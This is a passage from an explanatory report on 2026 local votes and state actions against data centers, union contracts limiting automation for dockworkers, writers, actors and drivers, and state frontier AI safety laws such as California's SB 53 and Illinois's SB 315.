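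These local decisions have held up many projects. Data Center Watch, a research project backed by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted at least 120 proposals, worth nearly $200 billion in total, that local opposition disrupted in the first half of 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. S&P Global counted more than 145 projects delayed or canceled by early August, according to HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Disrupted or delayed projects may still go ahead, so neither figure shows how many opponents stopped for good.

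Utility commissions get less attention than zoning boards, although they decide how much of the grid's cost households pay. In 2025 Georgia's Public Service Commission, then under Republican control, approved about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, the largest expansion in the utility's history. Much of it will burn fossil fuels and serve data centers. The commissioners and the company said that a rule adopted the same year would protect other customers from the cost. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution notes that the rule is not part of state law and does not apply to electric cooperatives, which the commission does not regulate.

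### The ballot measures

In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, a Milwaukee suburb with a data center project backed by President Donald Trump, held the first U.S. referendum to restrict data centers, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates a tax district with project costs above $10 million. Such districts use future growth in property taxes to pay for development. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86% to 14%, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (CP&DR, 2026). At least one project there was nearly ready to build.

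Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, had identified five local measures on data centers for 2026 by April and 38 by September. Citizens had put 31 of those 38 on the ballot by petition (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). The results therefore come mostly from places where opponents had already organized and don't represent the whole country. But in national polls from May to September, between 65% and 75% of Americans also opposed a data center in their community.

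Voters sided against data centers on 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped them. The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The defeated ones included four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, for a proposed $6 billion data center. Only half of the 40 results imposed a ban or moratorium, and nine were advisory, so the total is a better measure of public opinion than of legal change.

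News reports gave several different totals for the same election, mostly because they counted different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 33 | Restrictive measures that had passed by early November 4, before officials finished counting |
| 38 | Jurisdictions that voted on November 3, some of them on several measures |
| 41 | Ballotpedia's count of measures on November 3, in ten states |
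| 45 | Redbud Consulting's count of measures on November 3 |
| 47 | Ballotpedia's count of measures from January to November 13 |

Ballotpedia counts 47 data center measures decided in 2026, 41 on November 3 and six earlier in the year. Voters favored limits in 46 of the 47, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution wrongly gives 47 as the number for election day. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 45, and its difference from Ballotpedia's 41 is harder to explain. Both counts include advisory questions and rules that require voter approval, so the two organizations may have found different local contests or grouped them differently.

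Ohio had 21 of the 41 local measures that could limit data center growth. Many Ohio towns capped power demand instead of banning all data centers. Sunbury banned those above 25 megawatts with 79% of the vote, threatening a planned $2 billion Amazon project, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026). Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry requires developers seeking certain tax incentives for very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees. Campaigners also want a state constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, but their proposal did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

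Harwood was the only place to vote the other way on November 3. Its measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the town approved a large industrial project, and voters rejected it by 325 to 105. Applied Digital's campus would have gone ahead either way. The mayor and the regional chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure, and a councilman warned that the company might take its project and the tax revenue elsewhere. Michael Swartz, who led the petition, objected to the town's ballot wording and told a reporter that "even I would've voted no," according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*.

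Clarksville followed on December 1. Around 65% of about 1,006 voters upheld two ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for the Serverfarm project and cut the project's property taxes by 65% for 30 years. The city does not have to repay the bonds. Hobbs thought Serverfarm's spending in the town, including a $150,000 donation to the school district, had helped persuade voters. Including Clarksville's two measures, voters had favored limits on 46 of 49 measures that year. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote on a moratorium for December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled a vote on a ban for December 15.

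In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had already begun, local officials supported the project and the vote could not directly stop it, which may explain the results. Residents had little to gain from rejecting the company and could see the revenue they might lose. Hobbs and Swartz both said they wanted better terms or a fairer process, which is harder to argue for to voters than a ban.

Most of the votes will not affect projects that already have permits, because state laws often protect a developer's vested right to finish an approved project. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written for developers and investors, adds that new limits make existing data centers more valuable, because they face less new competition and can charge higher rents. Stigler described this effect, which arises even though the owners did not ask for the limits. The largest cloud companies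 own many sites but also want to build many more, so they may still lose overall.

### Governors and Congress

State governments began to act before the election. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a one-year moratorium on data centers after the legislature passed a bill, and Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, halted state permits for them, according to *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners in Common Dreams. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law in May that he said would protect customers' bills and natural resources. California and Pennsylvania chose regulations that let the industry keep building, and most of California's do not take effect until 2028.

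Texas Governor Greg Abbott promised in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but a year later he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state was still issuing some, and that officials shut down the automatic system that granted them. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium of her own. She won in November. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A lasting moratorium there would therefore affect the industry far more than any of the local votes.

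Democrats also won the governorships of Georgia and Ohio. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has pledged to pause data center construction by executive order while the state studies its economic and environmental effects, although it is unclear whether the order would survive a legal challenge. The legislature is another obstacle to limits, since Republicans there blocked attempts to pause the industry's tax breaks in each of the past two years.

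Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, supports a "conditional moratorium" that would let companies build if they covered 100% of utility costs and employed only union labor, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, which cites CNBC. The payment condition would protect households, as in the last row of the worked example. The labor condition would not lower electricity bills, and it supports Yandle's point that workers can also use regulation to protect their interests. A very large company could probably meet both conditions more easily than a small one.

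Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium. More than 500 organizations have called for one, but most Democrats in Congress had not backed it by October. House Democrats overwhelmingly supported a different bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Common Dreams says contained only nonbinding suggestions to state and local governments. Senator Chuck Schumer called it a "fraud", and Senate Democrats helped defeat it. A weak bill with a reassuring name is consistent with corrosive capture, but critics' descriptions of the bill do not show that companies asked for it to be weak. Trump, who supports data centers, would also have to sign any national moratorium.

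### What an exit poll can show

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. The Free Press Journal reports that the combined 56% covered AI as well as data centers. A voter worried about losing a job to AI could therefore have given the same answer as one worried about a higher electricity bill.

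An exit poll is good evidence of how common an opinion is among voters and how opinions differ between the parties, but much weaker evidence of why people voted as they did. Voters may call an issue major because their candidate talked about it, and one voter can call several issues major. Most importantly, an exit poll does not record how the same people would have voted if data centers had not been an issue. Data centers also tend to matter less in polls that ask about other concerns. According to HeadTopics, AI and data centers ranked last of five issues, behind concerns such as corruption, the war in Iran and the cost of living, in an election-day poll cited by the Washington Post, which also gave the 56% figure.

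Opposition to data centers often failed to change votes, and the clearest evidence comes from Republicans. Most of them opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Other evidence suggests that opposition to data centers had some effect on voting. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, based on an August survey of 1,000 American adults, reports that 48% of those who opposed a local data center planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican. Much of that gap is unsurprising, since Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers (76% to 52%). Opposition was still linked to planning to vote for a Democrat after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics,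 but people could have adopted the position of a candidate they already preferred.

Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI, found that counties with large data center projects moved further toward the Democrats than counties without them. In the 28 Georgia counties with such projects, the shift was 3.3 points larger than the median. But developers choose sites for their land and power, often near growing cities, and those counties may have been moving left for other reasons.

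The size of the Democratic victory also makes it hard to attribute the results of the governors' races to data centers. Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5, and Republicans had not gained members in any chamber. The Republican Senate campaign committee nevertheless called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted’s neck" in a memo, referring to Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who lost to Sherrod Brown. If politicians believe that data centers caused his defeat, they will act on that belief whether or not it is true.

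### The industry's reply

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, says data centers bring jobs, tax revenue and investment, and that a moratorium can do long-term damage. He also concedes that the industry must do more to earn local trust. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. Chris Clark, who runs the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, calls some projects "lifelines" for rural communities.

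The public accepts part of this argument. In CBS News polling from earlier in 2026, more people thought data centers would help local tax revenue than thought they would hurt it. The argument about jobs is weaker. Clarksville's $6.6 billion project will bring just over 200 permanent jobs, or about $33 million of investment for each one. Construction employs many more people, but only until the building is finished. Two hundred jobs can still matter a lot in a small town, which helps explain why local officials and state residents may judge the same project differently.

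Companies respond to concerns about electricity by saying that large customers can pay their own costs. That would remove the strongest financial objection, but the promise needs an enforceable rule that also covers projects companies abandon. The National Law Review advises developers that they may win approval more easily if they fund their own infrastructure or generate power on site. Trump has suggested that companies pay affected communities a "dividend", and claimed without evidence that such deals had made unpopular data centers popular.

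Some companies have changed how they deal with communities. Amazon has promised cleaner backup generators and more information about its water use. OpenAI now calls its data centers "compute campuses". Sam Burleigh, who helped found a group opposing an Amazon-backed project in Pennsylvania, dismisses these efforts as propaganda. His criticism is fair when applied to the new name, but cleaner generators would reduce one of the harms that residents complain about.

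Clark also warns that a company whose project is stopped may go elsewhere. It might face opposition there too. More than 100 groups began two days of protests in 15 European countries on November 6, and residents have resisted projects in Chile, India, the suburbs of Tokyo, Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*.

### How far the opposition concerns AI safety

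When the survey researchers asked opponents in August to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale. Safety therefore motivates a minority of opponents. It may matter more than the 13% suggests, because people who think AI does more harm than good are also more likely to oppose a local data center, according to CBS News. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says data centers symbolize voters' fears of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices.

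The rules reflect very little of this concern about AI. Local measures set limits on megawatts, acres, gallons, dollars or months. None of the main types that Ballotpedia lists requires a developer to test an AI system or report an accident, so none is a safety standard. A ban on large data centers applies equally to a building that trains the most capable AI models and one that stores photographs. Some critics also doubt that the 25-megawatt threshold, which towns chose to keep out the largest campuses, has a clear technical basis.

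Limits on data center construction could affect safety indirectly by slowing the growth of the computing power that AI developers use for training. Enough states would have to act together, since a company refused in one town can try another. A slowdown would also affect harmless uses of computing, and developers would not be obliged to use the extra time for safety work.

The movement's larger effect on safety may come through politics. In the Common Dreams article, campaigners call on Democrats to combine a national moratorium with a ban on "superintelligence", citing a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 79% of voters said safety was more important than innovation in AI. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded to the election by asking the incoming House to prioritize AI regulation and call the heads of AI companies to testify.

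Voters in Coweta County, Georgia, will decide on January 12, 2027, whether to remove the provisions for data centers from the county's zoning rules, according to WSB Radio's *Special election set for voters to decide*. A developer wants to build a $17 billion project in the county.

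## Limits won by unions

Workers who expect a machine to take their jobs must rely on a union contract, a legislature, a city council or a regulator for protection. Dockworkers, screenwriters and actors went on strike and won written limits on automation. Truck and taxi drivers asked lawmakers to require a human operator in self-driving vehicles and have won much less, even though arguing for safety sounds more public-spirited than demanding to keep jobs.

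### Dockworkers

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts. It bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines and port employers. Before their contract expired in 2024, ILA President Harold Daggett demanded "absolute, airtight language that there be no automation or semi-automation", according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). That wording would have blocked further use of equipment that ports in Virginia and New Jersey already had. Employers resisted because they wanted to move more cargo through existing terminals.

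In October 2024 the union stopped container shipping on both coasts for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted Longshoremen USMX Reach Tentative Agreement on All Terms* (2025) reports that shipping prices jumped and cargo backed up at 36 ports. President Joe Biden declined to intervene, although federal law allows a president to do so in port disputes. The dockworkers returned after employers offered a 62% raise over six years, taking top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The two sides gave themselves until January 15, 2025, to reach an agreement on automation.

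Talks broke down again in November, apparently over rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard. A dockworker can run several of these cranes at once from an office, according to the Journal of Commerce. The sides reached a deal a week before the deadline, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it, according to Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract, avoid strike* (2025). The full contract, published by USMX (2026), runs until September 30, 2030.

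| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Full automation | No fully automated terminals or container-handling equipment, meaning any "devoid of human interaction" |
| Cranes that unload ships | No remote operation |
| New yard cranes | Remote operation allowed, but a union member must control the container's movement when loading or unloading ships and trucks; at least one operator per crane while ship and truck work overlap |
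| Yard cranes already in use | Current staffing continues |
| Clerical work | No automation, AI or quantum computing |
| Other new technology | No purchase or use until the two sides agree on staffing or complete a dispute procedure |

The definition of full automation is narrow, so a crane that makes most of its movements by itself is still allowed if a dockworker controls part of the job. Matt Leech, the head of the terminal operator Ports America, summarized the ban as "literally no robots doing the work" and distinguished automation from technology in general, according to Lloyd's List (2025). The union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. It settled for staffing rules on partial automation, though Daggett claimed "full protections".

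The union can delay partial automation but cannot veto it. An employer first notifies the union and negotiates locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle whatever remains, and unresolved issues go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator must issue a binding decision within 30 days after the arbitration ends. The process can therefore take about seven months plus the arbitration itself, or longer if both sides agree to extend it.

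Much of this predates the strike. The 2018 settlement (ILA, 2018) already prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment. It also barred semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree" on staffing. That wording appears stronger than the new text, under which completing the dispute procedure is enough. But the 2018 settlement also had a panel to break deadlocks, so the practical difference may be small. The union's clearest gains are the ban on remotely operated ship cranes, the minimum staffing for yard cranes and the provisions on AI, none of which were in the 2018 settlement.

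Under the new contract, if an auditor finds that a terminal has used technology in breach of the rules, the terminal pays $10,000 a day into a fund for local dockworkers. That is $3.65 million a year, or the regular pay of about 29 dockworkers earning $63 an hour for 2,000 hours. A terminal that could replace many more workers might find the penalty affordable. The stronger deterrent is the union's right to withhold labor if a terminal breaks the rules and refuses to acknowledge it.

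Under the published contract, the staffing minimum applies to new semi-automated cranes, and existing ones keep their current staffing. Labor Notes, writing before the text was public, had reported that employers would add one job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in place.

Some of the contract's job protections now refer to safety. In 2018 the stated aim was to protect the workforce while improving "efficiency and capacity". The new contract adds safety and productivity to that list, and employers must describe how any technology they propose would affect safety. But no technology has to pass a safety test, and the dispute procedure focuses largely on staffing. According to an appendix, skilled operators with modern controls can stack containers two inches apart with precision comparable to automation. That supports the claim that humans can do the work, but it does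 not show that machines would do it dangerously.

Shippers have also paid dockworkers to accept labor-saving technology. Since 1960, when containers began to replace loose cargo, they have paid "container royalties" on each ton that union members do not pack or unpack. An arbitration award that year set the highest rate at $1 a ton. Royalties give dockworkers a reason to want more cargo, even when it takes fewer people to move each container.

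West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, whose contract recognizes that robotic terminals "necessarily" displace dock work and prohibits the union from interfering with labor-saving devices, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025). Daggett has used the results of that contract as a warning. In a 2023 speech reported by S&P Global (2023), he showed a video with the claim that automation at terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated about 600 jobs.

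### Screenwriters and actors

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days (DLA Piper, 2023), and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck. Both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios. Neither union won a general ban on AI, but the writers' contract barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. These terms reduce what a studio can save by using AI to write a first draft and paying a writer less to fix it.

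The writers' 2026 contract runs until May 1, 2030. It keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to notify the guild when they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, according to WGA (2026). The guild may then ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers, but it cannot block the license or insist on payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the deal fairly light on AI. The guild had concentrated on its strained health fund, to which the companies agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more, and this left it with less bargaining power for other demands.

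A digital replica imitates a particular performer, while a "synthetic" is an AI-generated character that looks human but does not resemble any identifiable performer. The actors' 2023 contract required consent for many uses of replicas, but for synthetics it required studios only to notify the union and bargain.

The actors' 2026 contract changes several of these rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

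- From July 2027 studios will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a digital replica. The old contract allowed this without consent.
- Replicas that a studio makes from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor, receive the same protection as scanned ones.
- When a studio uses a replica that it did not create, it must pay at least the day rate, plus residuals where a live actor would earn them.
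- During a strike, studios may not use a replica in any case where consent is required and the actor could refuse to work.

The new rule on synthetics is the closest Hollywood has come to restricting displacement itself. Studios state that they do not intend to give a synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production, and they must show that a digital replica could not bring the same value. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* notes that the phrase is very subjective. A studio might argue that lower cost is a value, the union would answer that the rule excludes cost, and an arbitrator may have to decide.

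The remedy may matter more than the test. If a studio breaks the rule, the union can seek damages above what a human actor would have earned. Suppose a role pays $20,000, a synthetic performer costs $5,000, and the union has a 50% chance of proving a breach. If damages were capped at the actor's pay, the studio would expect to spend $15,000 ($5,000 plus half of $20,000) and would save money by breaking the rule. With damages of $60,000, it would expect to spend $35,000, more than the actor's pay.

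The training clause is weaker. When a studio is paid to license performances to an outside company for AI training, it must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the license. These duties do not cover licenses to affiliated companies, so a studio could train an AI system within its own corporate group without notifying the union.

The 2026 agreements came without a strike threat, AP reported. More than 91% of voting actors approved their contract, but turnout was 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 18% of eligible members voted for it. Low turnout may reflect contentment or indifference, and it doesn't show much about whether members would have struck for stronger limits.

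### Drivers

Most taxi drivers who would lose work to a robotaxi do not work for the company that runs it. They can strike against their own employers, if they have any, but a strike would send customers to the robotaxi company. Truck drivers have more leverage when a unionized carrier buys the vehicles, but a new driverless carrier need not have a union contract. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, have therefore campaigned for laws requiring a human operator on board.

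In 2023, California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human safety operator in autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing law already gave the state enough authority, and he vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. State rules at the time did not allow driverless trucks of that weight, so the vetoes left the Department of Motor Vehicles to decide whether to allow them.

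Drivers had more success slowing robotaxis in the Northeast. In Boston, Teamsters backed a 2025 city council proposal to require a human safety operator in each vehicle and a study before any commercial service. New York City allowed Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to begin tests in 2025 only with a specialist behind the wheel. Companies needed a change in New York law to operate without a driver, so drivers only had to block that change. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxi service outside the city, but she withdrew the plan the next month for lack of support in the legislature.

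The safety argument is that software can fail in ways its designers did not expect, and that a person on board could take over, deal with a breakdown or follow a police officer's directions. The risk is greater with heavy trucks because they do more damage. The job argument is that driving supports many people without college degrees, and that companies would keep most of the savings from replacing drivers. If driverless vehicles become safer, the safety argument will weaken, but companies will buy more of them, which will strengthen the job argument.

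Crash data now provide a fairly good test of the safety argument for robotaxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same cities. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

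The researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result, although the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and relied on crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, and at that rate human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance studied.

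These results weaken the case for requiring an operator in Waymo's cars. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over some distance and driverless cars cause 15. A safety operator could prevent at most those 15. If operators' wages made the service too expensive to run, passengers would return to human drivers, and there would be 100 crashes instead of 15. The requirement could then lead to more injuries than it prevented, if Waymo's advantage holds as the service grows.

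The evidence does not support the same conclusion about trucks, which were the subject of both California bills. Waymo's data come from cars on city routes, and a loaded truck on a highway takes far longer to stop. One company's safety record also does not show that another company's vehicles are safe. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

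A human operator requirement is the clearest case of a job demand written as a safety rule. It guarantees one job per vehicle but sets no limit on crashes. A rule concerned only with safety could require each company to show a lower crash rate than human drivers or lose its permit. The Teamsters may be trying to protect both jobs and public safety, but for robotaxis the available evidence is against their safety claim.

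Federal law gives unions a reason to present driver requirements as safety measures. It largely prevents states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, but leaves them power over safety. A state law requiring drivers for the stated purpose of preserving jobs would be easier to challenge in court than one requiring them for safety.

### Dismissal by software

California lawmakers have also tried to limit employers' use of AI to manage workers. State Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act" of 2025, SB 7, would have restricted automated systems in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It would also have required notices to applicants and workers, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. The legislature passed it despite opposition from business groups, Law360 reported.

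Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and argued that it failed to address misuse directly. The notice requirement could have covered ordinary scheduling software, so his criticism had some basis, but narrowing the bill also suited the employers who had opposed it.

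In 2026, McNerney introduced another bill, SB 947, which covers only discipline and dismissal. As introduced, it would also have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict their future behavior, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). That ban does not appear in accounts of the final bill.

The final version would bar employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If a system was the main basis for the decision, a person would have to review and corroborate it. Workers would have a right to know the system's role and could request the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). These rights would make it easier to detect a manager who approves the software's recommendation without reading it, though workers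 would still need to request and understand the data.

The legislature sent SB 947 to Newsom at the start of September. He had until September 30 to sign or veto it, and the bill would take effect on January 1, 2027 if signed, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

The bill would do little about displacement. A human manager could still lay off a department and give its work to AI, because the bill regulates how an employer decides to dismiss someone but not the reason. Many workers want the protection it would give them against unexplained scores and software errors, but dockworkers obtained much more.

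### Why the results differ

A union contract needs only the consent of the union and the employer. When the dockworkers struck, ships waited offshore, each day of delay cost employers money, and they could not move the port to another coast. Employers could also pass much of the cost of a settlement on to importers and then to shoppers, who pay a little more for each item and rarely notice. Unions benefit here because the gains go to a small group while the costs are spread across many people, an imbalance that Dickinson also sees behind the influence of large technology companies.

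Film studios were also vulnerable to a strike, but less so, because they can keep selling old films and move production abroad. A company outside the AMPTP that makes films entirely with AI has no obligations under either contract. Hollywood's protections are therefore more secure where audiences want known actors and writers than where they are content with anything new.

Port workers and actors both bargained over automation partly to preserve their power to bargain later, since a strike may no longer stop production once the machines are in place. Labor Notes reports that port employers wanted automated equipment in part to weaken the effect of strikes. A studio with digital replicas could likewise keep filming while its actors picketed, so the actors sought a ban on using replicas during strikes.

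Drivers could not stop production at a robotaxi company, so they needed elected officials to act for them. Their unions have influence in California's legislature because they are important allies of its Democratic majority. The governor answers to the whole state, including riders who want the service and technology companies with as much at stake as the drivers. The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 947 by 29 votes to 9, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). That is more than the 27 votes needed to override a veto, but the legislature almost never overrides one. A company that loses in both chambers can therefore usually still stop a bill by persuading the governor to veto it.

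City councils are closer to local drivers and more willing to listen to them, but often have little legal power. In California, state agencies license driverless vehicles, so a council can complain but cannot refuse a permit. The agencies can, but their legal task is to decide whether a vehicle is safe, and refusing a safe vehicle to protect drivers' jobs would exceed it. This explains why drivers who wanted to protect their jobs argued to regulators about crashes, while the dockworkers could write "workforce protection" into a contract without proving any danger.

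Contracts are also temporary. The writers' agreement expires in May 2030, the actors' in June and the dockworkers' in September. If AI systems can do much more of these workers' jobs by then, employers will have more to gain from removing the limits and, where they already use replacements, less to fear from a strike.

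## State laws on frontier AI

The limits that unions won protect jobs but do not require AI companies to show that their systems are safe. State legislators have tried to fill that gap with bills on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The governor vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors.

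### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to regulate models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, a cap of at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

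Most of the industry, including Google, opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would burden startups. Anthropic instead asked for changes, including the removal of a planned state agency and of penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

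Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A state working group then emphasized transparency and reporting in its final report. Wiener built the group's findings into a new bill, SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

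Newsom's stated objection does not explain why he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main difference between the bills was what they required of developers. SB 53 has no general duty of care and no shutdown requirement. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocol, with the results going to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final version only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

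A bill that loses its most demanding parts between drafts is consistent with corrosive capture, but also with a governor wanting to collect evidence before imposing tests, as his working group had recommended. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) calls the signing the end of a lobbying battle with companies such as OpenAI and Meta, but the fact that companies lobbied does not show which changes they caused.

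### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must be one in which the model gives expert help with weapons such as biological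 ones, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines incidents narrowly, so the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, counts only if it causes death or injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

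### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, takes a similar approach. So does Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from the other two states.

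| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue |
| What they publish | Safety protocol and audit report, both redacted | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework | Framework, model reports and audit findings |
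| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, and notice to law enforcement if danger is imminent |
| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, enforced by the attorney general | No new right to sue, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation | No private lawsuits | No private lawsuits |
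| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million per violation |

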